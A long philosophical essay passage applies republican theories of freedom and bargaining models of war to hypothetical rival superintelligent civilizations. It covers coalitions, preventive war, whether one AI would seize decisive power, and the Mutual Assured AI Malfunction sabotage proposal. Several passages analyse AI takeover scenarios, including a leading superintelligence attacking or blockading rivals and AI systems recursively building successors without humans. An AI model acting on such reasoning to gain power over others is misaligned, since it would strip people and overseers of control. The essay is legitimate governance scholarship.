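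During China's Three Kingdoms period, Shu and Wu allied against Wei, the strongest of the three, but they also fought each other over territory. When Wei conquered Shu in 263, Wu sent help that arrived too late, then sent troops to seize part of Shu's land. Wei's successor state conquered Wu in 280. The alliance had helped both weaker kingdoms survive for decades, but neither could rely on the other.

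Three historical cases cannot establish how three-power systems usually behave, and all three involved armies that could march to the enemy's capital. They do show that an ally that protects a weak power in one decade can attack it in another. The effect of changing strength on a balance is a separate problem, but even if shares of strength stay fixed, C can use its fleet in two ways.

### The coalition problem

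B's exposure to A and C illustrates Kolodny's objection that people could always band together against anyone. Dowding (2011), in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, finds a problem with Pettit's answer that only actual coalitions dominate people. If Pettit is right, we need to know people's dispositions and what they expect of one another, as well as their institutions, to tell who is free.

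We also could not tell whether B is free by counting fleets. With exactly the same fleets, B might be free or unfree depending on what A and C believe about each other.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, turns the objection into a dilemma. Citizens need a state to protect them from one another, but they also need protection from the state. On Pettit's theory, that protection comes from the people's readiness to resist, if necessary by revolution. No citizen can carry out a revolution alone, so the people must hold this power together, even before they have organized. But a group that can overthrow a government can also do what it likes to any one citizen. The people therefore dominate each individual if they have this power, and the state dominates everyone if they don't.

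To support this, Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him but none of whom could alone. In one version, the first master wants to attack him and the other two refuse to help. In another, all three are benevolent. In both versions the slave has good reason to flatter his masters, and Simpson concludes that he is unfree. He thinks it would be strange if subjection to one person's will took away freedom but subjection to a group's did not.

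He gives a real parallel from rural India, where upper-caste villagers have lynched Dalits, members of the lowest castes, for using a communal well. A strong young Dalit with a knife could fight off one attacker but not two. Suppose everyone in his village now rejects the caste system, and he draws water without thinking about danger. Only the villagers' moral convictions stop them from attacking him. Republicans deny that a master's good character makes his slave free, so it is hard to see how they can say the villagers' good character makes the Dalit free.

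Simpson's test for group power is to imagine that all the members of a group decide to attack together, while everyone else's intentions stay the same. If the attack would succeed, the group already has the power to carry it out. By this test, every pair among A, B and C dominates the third, so all three are unfree, however long they live in peace.

Simpson recommends dropping the requirement that something external control other people's power. Freedom would then depend partly on civic virtue, since no institution can protect a person from every group that might form. On this view, B could be free if A and C were firmly enough committed to leaving it alone. A superintelligent system's commitments might be very firm, but A has no such commitment, because it would attack if it expected to win with small enough losses.

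### Groups that could act and groups that could form

In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit reject Simpson's test. They imagine a woman who jogs the same route through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could attack her successfully, but nobody could do it alone. Even if two of her neighbours would like to attack her together, they cannot do so unless each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows, and both have a plan in mind, such as a time and place to meet. Finding a partner is risky, because the suggestion would horrify most people.

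Lovett and Pettit call a group a capable team if its members, on forming a shared wish, would know that they shared it and how to act on it. Such a team dominates its potential victim even if its members don't currently wish to attack. In their example, the white customers in an early twentieth-century café in the American South all know that if one of them orders a black customer to leave, the others will support the order and, if necessary, help enforce it. They dominate him even if nobody says anything. Strangers in an ordinary café today usually have no such understanding and don't dominate one another.

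The same distinction answers Simpson's dilemma about the people. Citizens may know that others will support them if they protest against an abusive government, and they may belong to organizations that could lead the resistance. That doesn't mean they could count on the same support for attacking a random neighbour. In a healthy democracy, someone who called for such an attack would probably turn people against himself.

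This is a good reply for a society of millions, but Lovett and Pettit concede that a few masters might very easily become a capable team. The slave might then have good reason to fear them. Lovett and Pettit maintain that he is still not dominated, because he fears a power that the masters would probably acquire but do not yet have. Similarly, an employee might have good reason to defer to someone whose vote will decide her salary, even if that person has no power to interfere with her basic liberties.

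A, B and C resemble the few masters much more than the residents near the park. A and C know what each other wants because their values are not secret. Each can see that together they would have seven tenths, and that attacking B from two sides would be an obvious plan. If their systems could exchange proposals and check each other's sincerity in seconds, a single message might be enough to turn a potential coalition into a capable one.

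They might not need even that. If A and C can each predict how the other would respond to an attack on B, they could know, without ever discussing it, that they would support each other. B would then be in the position of the black customer in the café. Lovett and Pettit's own account implies that A and C already dominate B in this case, whatever either intends.

Distance might prevent this kind of cooperation. If A and C are 2.5 million light-years apart, A has to wait five million years for a reply, however fast its computers are. During that time C's plans might change, and B might learn of the proposal. Delays would give much less protection to powers that share borders inside one galaxy. If widely separated powers had agreed on a joint plan before they dispersed, they could carry it out on schedule without further messages.

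How quickly a coalition could form matters only relative to how quickly its victim could respond. Suppose that A and C could agree on an attack in a day, but B would need a thousand years to build the defences to survive it. It makes almost no practical difference to B whether A and C can attack together now or only tomorrow. A republican could therefore treat a coalition as already able to attack if it could form before its victim could protect itself.

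This proposal would count too many groups unless it also considered what stops them from forming. Strangers in a café could agree within a minute to throw someone out, but anyone who suggested it would risk the others' disapproval and having the police called. A also runs some risk if it approaches C, because C could tell B about the offer and join B against A. With shares of 4, 3 and 3, B and C together would be a serious threat to A. But C might gain more by accepting, or by refusing and saying nothing.

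Lovett and Pettit rely on government to make hostile cooperation difficult, and they agree with Simpson that it is "a triumph of governance" when spontaneous group violence is unlikely. A, B and C have no government over them. Common institutions might also make hostile cooperation difficult, by making it dangerous to propose an attack, but a balance of power leaves each of the three free to negotiate with anyone. Lovett and Pettit's reply to the coalition problem may therefore work for citizens but not for a small number of superintelligent powers.

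### Free civilizations and unfree members

Even if the coalition problem were solved, the balance would protect only civilizations, and their inhabitants might still live under tyrants. Pettit holds that the domination of a group matters only because of what it does to the group's members, and his 2010 article *A Republican Law of Peoples* applies this view to states. If citizens control their state but outsiders control what it does, the citizens lose some control over their own lives.

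Gädeke (2016) explains in *The Domination of States* that Pettit gives only some states a claim against outside domination. They must be representative, which usually means that their people control them through elections and other ways of holding officials to account. In later work, Pettit allows that an undemocratic state may qualify if it is effective and does not oppress its people. Oppressive states and states too weak to provide basic services do not qualify. He says it "would be madness" to treat their freedom from outside domination as an ideal, because doing so could amount to licensing mass murder.

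Suppose that A creates trillions of minds, makes all their decisions for them and deletes any that object. On Pettit's view, A's rulers would have no complaint if B and C gained control over them. But the balance of power works the same way whether A is such a regime or a democracy. As long as A is essential, other powers have a reason to preserve it, and B may have to defend A's rulers against C to stay safe itself. A balance that made intervention impossible would also make those rulers more secure. D might have nobody to defend it even if it governed its people much better.

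If C consists entirely of mathematical machinery, none of which has experiences or makes choices of its own, then it has no members whose freedom could matter, and Pettit's argument for protecting states would not apply to it. Someone might still have reason to regret C's destruction, perhaps for the sake of the mathematics.

Gädeke disagrees with Pettit about oppressive states. Her argument begins with the fact that a group's decisions do not always mirror its members' opinions. Suppose three councillors in B must decide whether to build a fleet, and each will support it only if they believe both that A is planning an attack and that a fleet would stop it. The first councillor believes both claims, the second believes only that A is planning an attack, and the third believes only that a fleet would stop one. A majority accepts each claim, but a majority also votes against the fleet. To act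 consistently, the council needs a way to reason as a group, and it may reach a decision that most of its members would have rejected on their own.

Outsiders can interfere with this shared reasoning without controlling any member's private life. An orchestra can choose to play a Mahler symphony and a state can choose to provide free health care, but no individual can make either choice alone. If A could veto such decisions in B, it would dominate B's inhabitants as participants in a common enterprise.

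Gädeke argues that this also applies to people whose state does not represent them. They still have what she calls constitutive power, roughly the power to found or remake their political order together. An outsider that dominates their state dominates them in at least that respect. She therefore wants the international order to recognize every state, without ignoring what rulers do to their own people.

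Poland's history gives her argument some support. Before the partitions, nobles held nearly all political rights and most peasants were serfs, so Poland's independence did little for the freedom of most Poles. But the constitution of 1791 placed peasants under the protection of the law, at least in principle, and strengthened a state that might have reformed further. Russia invaded to overturn the constitution, and even Poles who had no political rights lost the chance to live in a better state.

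It is less clear that A's minds would have anything similar to lose. If A had designed them so that they could never want a different political order or act together to create one, they might have constitutive power only in name. Foreign control of A would then take little from them, and liberation might give them powers they had never had. If they were able and willing to organize, Gädeke's objection to dominating A would be much stronger.

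She also rejects the argument that outsiders may dominate a state if this reduces domination within it. In her view, the argument mistakes domination, which is a continuing relationship, for a single exercise of power that could produce a good result. If B and C defeated A's rulers and kept control of A, they might treat A's minds much better than the rulers had, but they would still dominate those minds.

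## Shifts in relative power

A balance that protects B today may not protect it in ten years. Suppose A and B could each hope to win a war now, but both know A is about to become much stronger. B can attack while its chances are still good, or wait and live beside a more powerful neighbour. A would gladly promise never to exploit its new strength, and B would gladly accept, since war would badly damage both. But as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that B couldn't rely on the promise once A is dominant, so B may attack now.

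This is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some agreement to war but cannot rely on each other to keep it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed that such a problem can cause a war even if neither side misunderstands the other. B may fight even if it does not expect an attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger.

Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, which would have let Russia push harder in the Balkans even if it never attacked Germany or Austria. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody would have believed it would keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon claims only that this made German leaders much more willing to risk war, not that it alone caused the First World War.

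Superintelligent powers may judge each other more accurately than human governments do, but that would not solve the problem of shifting power, and better information can even make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted.

### The condition for preventive war

We can work out how large a shift in power has to be before B attacks. We ignore C and suppose that one unit of resources becomes available each year. Whoever wins a war gets all of it from then on, but because of the war B loses a share cB of each year's resources and A loses a share cA. A's chance of winning is p1 this year and p2 from next year onwards. Both sides value next year's resources at d times this year's, where the discount factor d is slightly less than 1.

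If B attacks now, it can expect 1 − p1 − cB every year. Over the whole future, this is worth

(1 − p1 − cB)/(1 − d).

If B waits, A can give it at most the whole of this year's resources, which is 1. From next year, A could get p2 − cA a year by fighting and will not settle for less, so B can hope for at most 1 − p2 + cA. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d(1 − p2 + cA)/(1 − d).

B attacks if war is worth more than this. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − d and rearranging gives

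d·p2 − p1 > cB + d·cA.

The left side is roughly the shift in power, and the right side is roughly the two rivals' combined losses from war. Powell proves more generally that peace breaks down if power shifts in one period by more than the losses the two rivals would avoid by not fighting.

Suppose that p1 is 0.4, d is 0.95 and both costs are 0.1. The right side is then 0.195. If A's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.7, the left side is 0.265 and B attacks. If it will rise only to 0.55, the left side is 0.1225 and peace is possible. The threshold is a chance of about 0.63.

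The word "possible" matters because the calculation assumes that A makes the most generous offer it could be expected to keep. In Fearon's own model, the rising power sets the terms and leaves its rival just enough to prevent a war. The table shows what each course is worth to B, assuming in both peaceful cases that A gives B everything in the first year.

| A's later chance of winning | War now | Peace, if A is as generous as possible | Peace, if A takes all it can |
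|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 11.45 | 7.65 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 8.6 | 4.8 |

If A takes all it can, B attacks in both cases, and even a rise from 0.4 to 0.43 would make it attack. At 0.55, a generous A would leave B 55% of each year's resources, while a greedy one would leave it 35%. If A can dictate the terms, B depends on A's goodwill for the difference, much as a slave depends on a kindly master.

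A slower rise gives A more time to compensate B. If A took four years to reach 0.7, it could give B everything in each of those years, which would make peace worth about 10.2 to B, slightly more than war. But A would have to keep growing stronger while giving all its resources away.

Patience makes compensation harder. If B valued each year only a millionth less than the year before, A's rise would have to take about 180,000 years for the same gifts to be enough. A power that cares about the distant future has more reason to fight over who will control it, contrary to the common hope that powers with long horizons will be more peaceful.

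### Promises that change the balance

Powell argues that the same mechanism explains wars in which neither side is growing. If striking first gives a large advantage, each side's chance of winning could drop suddenly when the other attacks. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.6 and that each side loses the equivalent of 0.05 of the disputed total by fighting. Each side then needs at least 0.55 of the total to refrain from attacking, and these shares add up to more than the whole. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often so large. He thinks they more often narrow the range of settlements that both sides would keep, which makes war from other causes more likely.

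Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. B would have the same worry if A asked for a galaxy close to B's main settlements.

Another difficulty is that B may want a galaxy left entirely untouched, so half of it would be no use. Powell replies that A and B could still draw lots for it, with the same odds each would have in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting. Both would prefer the lottery in advance, but the loser would then have a reason to fight.

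A rising power can sometimes prevent a war by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. They may take this territory from a weaker state, as they did in the partition of Poland.

### Powers that grow at different speeds

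Superintelligent powers might grow much faster than any state has, and small differences in growth rate would then matter very soon. If A and B start equal, and A grows by 100% a year while B grows by 90%, A will be about 1.7 times as strong as B after ten years and 13 times as strong after fifty.

Suppose A's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two sides' combined resources. That chance will rise from 50% now to about 63% in ten years and 93% in fifty. If war reduces each side's expected share by 10 percentage points, as before, B can expect 40% of each year's resources by fighting now. After fifty years, A could credibly leave B at most 17%. B therefore has a strong reason to attack early, unless it cares mainly about the next few decades.

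C does not remove this danger. If A starts with 40% of all resources and grows at the faster rate, while B and C start with 30% each and grow at the slower one, A will have more than half in just under eight years. If the side with more resources always wins, B and C can defeat A together only before then. Each must therefore decide by then whether to attack, without knowing what the other will do once A is gone.

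Growth this fast could not continue for long, since doubling every year for a century would multiply a civilization's resources by about 10³⁰. Once A, B and C use everything within reach, their relative strength would change mainly through discoveries. These might become rare if little physics is left to discover, but one new weapon could shift power more quickly than decades of growth. Distance would add to the uncertainty, because B might not see signs of A's discovery until millions of years later.

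Strong defences would make shifts in relative power less dangerous. If one unit of defence can offset a hundred units of attack, A cannot conquer B even with 13 times B's resources. A's growth would then hardly change its chance of winning, so B would have little reason to attack before A grew stronger.

Powell also describes a reason for war that requires no shift in power. Staying armed is expensive, and a war that eliminates the rival ends the expense. Suppose that A and B each own half of everything and spend a tenth of the total on weapons every year. Peace leaves each with four tenths of the total. If each is equally likely to win a war, and the winner takes everything and can disarm, fighting is better for both as long as it destroys less than a fifth of everything. Even a balance that both sides expected to last forever could therefore lead to war if it were expensive enough to maintain.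 Cheap defences would reduce this danger too.

### One superintelligence or several

All this assumes that several superintelligences exist for long enough to form a balance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope for several, but argue provisionally that one would win. Their condition for this is that the leader can prepare an attack in less time than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. They expect hacking to favour the attacker while both sides are spending little. Their illustrative figures imply a chance of about 92% or more of a single winner for someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days.

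They then let the leader choose whether to attack. It has a preventive motive, because a rival left alone might overtake it and attack later. In their model, the leader should almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Its position is worse if it has many rivals or doesn't know whether it is ahead. If an attack had an independent 90% chance of disabling each of five rivals, it would disable all five only 59% of the time. An attacker unsure of its lead would also have to worry that someone else's attack would arrive first.

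In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay he calls highly speculative, Beren Millidge considers several powerful AI systems more likely than a single dominant one. He argues that one system can pull away only if it can double its capabilities in much less time than its nearest rival needs to catch up. If training a successor takes three to six months, as he thinks is common today, a leader that is a few months ahead has time for only one or two rounds of improvement before its rival catches up. He also suspects that self-improvement has diminishing returns, because developers have had to increase their inputs enormously to get steady progress. Building more chips and power stations takes months or years, however capable the system is.

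Millidge admits that these constraints might not last. An AI system might learn new skills without full retraining, as people do, and improve much faster. He also takes seriously the possibility that small leads grow by themselves. Human empires and companies become harder to coordinate as they expand. The parts of a superintelligence, however, might share information almost perfectly and have no private ambitions, so it could keep the advantages of size without most of these problems.

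A head start alone does not increase a system's relative lead. If two systems double their resources every year and one starts six months earlier, the earlier one will always have about 1.4 times the resources of the other. That ratio rises only if the larger system also grows faster, which might happen if size makes research more productive.

Millidge argues that coalitions can contain a runaway leader. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually keeps growing until nobody can stop him. Human opponents anticipate this and combine against him. Millidge expects superintelligences to do the same, and thinks their coalitions could hold one another in check indefinitely.

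This is plausible, but Qin's rivals also had good reason to unite and failed to. Superintelligences could communicate more easily than ancient kingdoms, which Millidge cites as support, but the leader could use the same channels to divide its rivals. Also, players in a game mostly try to win, while A, B and C want other things.

A single power could also take almost everything without destroying its rivals. Millidge suggests that one superintelligence might control most of the Sun's energy and prevent the others from launching probes to settle other galaxies. The blockade might have to last for thousands or millions of years, until the leader's settlements were secure. The other superintelligences would survive on Earth but have no share in a balance of power among the galaxies.

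A more pessimistic argument concerns the balance of power inside each country. Suppose the head of a government's superintelligence programme refuses to give up control of it. If the system can defeat the army, neither an order from the legislature nor troops sent by the president would do much to stop her. Everyone else would keep their rights only as long as she allowed it, even if the system was perfectly obedient and the country had been a democracy. Slow progress might prevent this if control of the technology were spread widely enough that no new system could overpower all the older ones. A system that refused orders to violate people's rights might also prevent it, but its own goals would have to be reliable, and the people running the programme could shape those goals while training it.

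The case for a single winner is strongest if progress comes in sudden jumps, and the case for several winners is strongest if many projects advance together in small steps. Superintelligence alone doesn't guarantee either outcome. Even if there were several superintelligent states, a ruler could still dominate the people within each one.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might also try to stop anyone from gaining a decisive lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a regime they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI. The threat of sabotage would preserve a balance of power.

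The means range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect sabotage to work because the most advanced systems depend on huge data centres that are hard to hide underground, most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. They most want to deter a "recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and build their own successors.

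MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it works differently. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state using MAIM disables a rival's project before the rival can use it. MAIM therefore does not depend on anyone surviving a first strike or identifying an attacker. It is closer to a small-scale preventive war, with data centres rather than a whole country as the target.

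States may act to prevent a rival's rise more often when doing so is less destructive. In the model above, if each side lost 0.01 from fighting instead of 0.1, B would attack over a rise in A's chance of winning from 0.4 to just 0.45. The comparison with MAIM is imperfect, because sabotage usually delays a rival and does not permanently decide who rules. Even so, states might sabotage rivals over shifts in power too small to justify a war.

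Critics have questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If success is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5, and rivals have a 90% chance of disabling it, the state still expects a net gain of 5 from trying. David Abecassis also doubts that the losses from sabotage would be large enough to stop a determined state.

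Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state presses on with its project. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid sabotage. If it refused all inspection and negotiation, others would know what it was planning. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is delay. But a state that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide its work, which makes it harder for others to know when to act.

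Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's designers admit. Rehman and colleagues worry that a state with poor intelligence would attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would have these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and regular talks. They are right that states might attack one another's data centres even without a doctrine like MAIM. But a doctrine that made such attacks respectable could lead to more of them, especially before the inspections were working.

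Abecassis also fears that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections would allow earlier limits. They think the limits need not be precise, because the United States has deterred attacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. That comparison is only partly helpful, because turning off a country's electricity is plainly hostile, whereas a company could gradually hand over its research to AI systems for ordinary commercial reasons, without any single step that looked like an attack.

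Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. If they are right, MAIM would risk conflict to prevent something that would not happen anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. This part of the dispute therefore depends on the same uncertainties that divide Millidge from those who expect a single winner.

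Such a regime also requires projects to stay vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM's supporters therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects too well. But each state would be safer if it secretly protected its own project while the others complied, so the proposal has its own commitment problem.

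As of 2026, the critics and defenders mostly agree that a race would be dangerous and that states would be tempted to interfere with one another. They still disagree about whether outsiders could recognize a decisive project in time, and whether an official policy of sabotage would reduce or increase that temptation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to the same situation and finds a significant risk of war before any state has built a superintelligence.

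### A licence to sabotage

Republicans should accept one of MAIM's main premises. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. On the republican view, Russia would be right to remain worried, because a state that could disarm all the others at will would dominate them even if it kept every promise.

Sole control of a superintelligence is not a basic liberty either, because a basic liberty is something everyone can have at once. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats are self-defence against a bid for complete power. The reply seems right as far as the bid itself is concerned, because preventing others from dominating you does not amount to dominating them.

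But the licence covers much more than real bids for mastery. Under MAIM, a rival disables a project when it perceives an imminent threat, and nobody else has to agree. The same data centres might be designing medicines or running hospitals. If B can shut them down whenever it judges that A has gone too far, B has uncontrolled power over many of A's ordinary activities, and A has the same power over B. This is much milder than being able to destroy each other's cities, but it is still a form of mutual domination on Schmidt's view.

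Vague limits make it worse. Hendrycks and Khoja defend them by pointing out that laws often use words like "reasonable". But when a law forbids unreasonable behaviour, a court decides what counts, and the accused can argue their case and appeal. Under MAIM, B decides, and A may learn what the limit was only after its computers have been sabotaged. Strategic ambiguity may help deterrence, but A can hardly distinguish it from being subject to B's whim.

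Republicans would have much less to object to if B sabotaged A only after inspectors had found a breach of published rules that both sides had helped to write. B would then be enforcing terms that A had accepted, much as Bob does with the key to Andrea's drinks cupboard. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to inspections and enforceable agreements of this kind. Until it does, A could reasonably prefer the licence to living under a single superintelligent power, and still deny that it was free.

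The licence also does little for countries that cannot use it. A small state with no means of disabling anyone's data centre would depend on the great powers to stop an attempt at domination. They might do so for their own reasons, but they might equally agree to share the technology among themselves, and they could then ignore the small state's objections.

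## Mixed constitutions and countervailing power

In a regime of mutual sabotage, B decides for itself whether A has gone too far and then enforces that verdict. Citizens of a republic also live beside powerful rivals, but a senate does not usually control its generals by threatening to attack them. For more than two thousand years, defenders of mixed constitutions, which divide power among distinct groups or offices, have described other ways for one power to restrain another.

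### The consul's grain

The best-known ancient account of a mixed constitution is in *The Histories* by Polybius, a Greek who spent years in Rome as a hostage in the second century BC. He wanted to explain how the Romans had conquered most of the Mediterranean world in about fifty years. He thought that every simple form of government decays, with kings becoming tyrants, aristocracies becoming oligarchies and democracies becoming mob rule. The Romans, he argued, had delayed this by combining all three forms, with two consuls who had the powers of kings, an aristocratic senate, and a people that voted in assemblies.

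Polybius explains that a consul on campaign depends on both the senate and the people, though he seems to have absolute power. His soldiers get no grain, clothing or pay unless the senate provides them, and the senate decides whether he keeps his command when his year is over. The people ratify or reject any peace he makes and hear him account for his conduct when he leaves office. The senate controls the treasury, but a single tribune, an official whom the common people elect to protect them, can stop it from passing a decree or even from meeting. The people also have reason to be careful with the senate, because senators judge most civil suits and can ruin anyone who holds a public contract.

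The senate can therefore stop a consul before he does any harm by withholding grain, and it loses very little by doing so. Schmidt calls this preventive control. B lacks it if all it can do is burn A's galaxies after an attack. B cannot copy the senate's method either, because A needs nothing from B.

The Roman checks failed when a commander no longer needed the senate. Julius Caesar raised legions at his own expense and grew rich by conquering Gaul. When the senate ordered him to give up his command in 49 BC, he marched into Italy. The tribune Metellus then tried to use his veto to stop Caesar from taking money from the treasury, and Caesar threatened to kill him. Metellus had the same legal power as earlier tribunes, but that power had only worked on people who were unwilling to use force against a tribune.

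Polybius admired Rome's equilibrium, but Machiavelli admired the conflict between its nobles and its people. In *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*, he argued that these two groups want different things in any republic, and that their conflict produced Rome's laws in favour of liberty. He was answering the many writers who thought luck and good soldiers had saved a disorderly city. When the common people wanted a law, they shut their shops, left the city together or refused to enlist. The nobles needed soldiers, so they gave way in part, and the office of tribune was one result. By Machiavelli's count, three hundred years of these disputes sent only eight or ten citizens into exile and killed very few.

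Machiavelli's argument offers some hope to rivals who will never agree, because it does not require agreement. But Rome's common people could win concessions by walking out only because the nobles needed them to fight its wars. The peace also did not last. In 133 BC, in a dispute over public land, a group of senators and their followers clubbed to death the tribune Tiberius Gracchus and about three hundred of his supporters. Machiavelli thought this dispute eventually destroyed the republic.

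### Ambition against ambition

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French magistrate Montesquieu generalized from Rome and England to argue that anyone who has power tends to abuse it, and that a free government must therefore be arranged so that power checks power. He separated making laws, carrying them out and judging cases, since a ruler who did all three could write a tyrannical law and then apply it tyrannically. He also distinguished the power to decide something from the power to stop someone else's decision. The Roman tribunes had the second, and Montesquieu wanted the executive to have it over legislation. The legislature would vote money for only a year at a time, because an executive with a permanent income would no longer depend on the legislature.

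Montesquieu saw that so many vetoes might leave the government unable to act. He answered that events force governments to act, so the branches would have to act together.

James Madison applied this reasoning to the new American constitution in *Federalist 51* (1788), one of a series of essays urging New Yorkers to ratify it. He did not expect written limits alone to restrain anyone, so he argued that each branch needed the means to resist the others and that its officials needed a personal motive to do so. An ambitious senator, for example, would defend the powers of the Senate. Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, and the Constitution limited its power by splitting it into two chambers and giving the president a veto.

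Madison called these arrangements auxiliary precautions, which supplemented the main control on the government, its dependence on the people. But the people might themselves oppress a minority. Madison expected a large republic to prevent this because it would contain so many interests and religious sects that a majority would seldom unite for an unjust purpose. Where a stronger faction can easily unite against a weaker one, he wrote, the weak are no safer than they would be without any government.

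By this standard, A, B and C are in a bad position because any two of them form a majority. Even a perfect copy of Madison's institutions would not protect the third if the other two controlled every branch.

### Restraint in the market

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith described a similar restraint that nobody had written into a constitution. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he argued that where a few large firms face little competition, countervailing power often grows up on the other side of the market and limits the exploitation that economists had expected. Workers formed strong unions where their employers were strong, and chain stores grew large enough to bargain with big manufacturers. Sears, a large American retailer, bought tyres from Goodyear at well below the usual price because Goodyear did not want to lose such a large customer.

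Galbraith thought one side's power gives the other a reason to organize, since there are profits to win back. If the same were true of civilizations, B and C would grow stronger or closer together whenever A became more threatening. But Galbraith admitted that countervailing power does not always appear, and governments had to help farmers and workers build theirs. He also thought it failed during inflation, when sellers have more customers than they can supply and no longer fear losing one.

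Sears's strongest threat against Goodyear was to buy its tyres elsewhere. That threat would have been much less effective if Goodyear had owned an army. Police and courts stopped either company from seizing the other's warehouses, so countervailing power worked within a constitution even though no constitution created it.

The economist George Stigler objected in 1954 that Galbraith had not explained why two powerful firms would restrain each other for the benefit of consumers when they could share monopoly profits. Poland's neighbours made a similar arrangement when they partitioned the country among themselves.

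### Blocking beforehand and punishing afterwards

One could say that a constitution requires its parts to act together and lets any of them stop the others before harm is done, while in a balance of power each can act alone and faces punishment afterwards.

Rome's mixed constitution worked mostly by stopping harmful acts beforehand, while nuclear deterrence works mostly by threatening punishment afterwards. But a civilization with a good enough shield can stop an attack beforehand without any constitution, and constitutions also punish people afterwards, through elections, trials and impeachment. For example, an American president can order a nuclear strike without asking Congress, which could respond only once the missiles were in the air.

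The case of Metellus suggests that a better test of a veto is whether someone who ignores it could still go ahead. A consul who defied the senate could not fight for long without grain. Caesar had obedient soldiers and a treasury within reach, so he could ignore the veto of Metellus, the tribune. If A promised to attack nobody without B's consent but kept full control of its own missiles, B, like Metellus, would have a veto it could not enforce.

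An ordinary Roman veto worked mostly because other people respected it, and constitutions make that respect more likely. Published rules let everyone see when an official has exceeded his powers, so people who might resist him do not first have to agree on what he has done wrong. Constitutions also separate offices from the people who hold them. A consul became an ordinary citizen after a year and could face prosecution, which gave him a reason to keep the consulship within limits. A, B and C never leave office, so none of them has to live under a power it has handed to someone else.

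Above all, the branches of a modern republic answer to the same people. If a president ignored Congress, soldiers and voters would have to decide which to support, and their habits of obedience might settle the dispute without a fight. In Wood's republican version of this answer, the people being watched must themselves watch the watchmen, by contesting decisions they find arbitrary, so there is no need for an endless series of higher authorities. A and B each have inhabitants, but their governments don't answer to a common body of citizens.

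### A union that was not quite a state

The American union before the Civil War is harder to classify because its members kept their own armed forces. In *The Philadelphian system*, Deudney (1995) treats it as a third kind of order, between a state and a system of independent states. He argues that republicans had a better theory of security than realists because they feared both attack from abroad, the danger under anarchy, and despotism at home, the danger under hierarchy.

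Deudney's alternative is negarchy, an order of mutual restraints that he defines as "the arrangement of institutions necessary to prevent simultaneously anarchy and hierarchy" (quoted in Craninckx's study of the Federalist essays, *A More Perfect Union*, 2023). In his later book *Bounding Power*, he adds that restraints can be material as well as political. Inoguchi (2008) explains in a review of the book that a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons may restrain violence until technology changes, and people then have to build institutions to restrain it.

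In the early union, control of arms was divided between the states and the federal government. The states kept militias and appointed their officers. Congress could call out the militias to enforce federal law, put down revolts and repel invasions, and the president commanded them only while they were in federal service. Congress could fund an army for no more than two years at a time. According to Daus-Haberle (2021), this division of control gave Congress, the states and the people substantial checks on the president's use of his war powers, because the militia, unlike the regular army, was a popular force with strong ties to the states. Madison estimated that a federal army could have at most 30,000 men and that a tyrant who used it would face nearly half a million militiamen.

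Two early episodes suggest that the federal government could use great force only when the states broadly agreed with it. In 1794 President George Washington called out about 13,000 militiamen from four states to suppress a revolt in western Pennsylvania against a tax on whiskey. In 1812 the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut, who opposed the new war with Britain, refused to supply the militia that President James Madison had called for.

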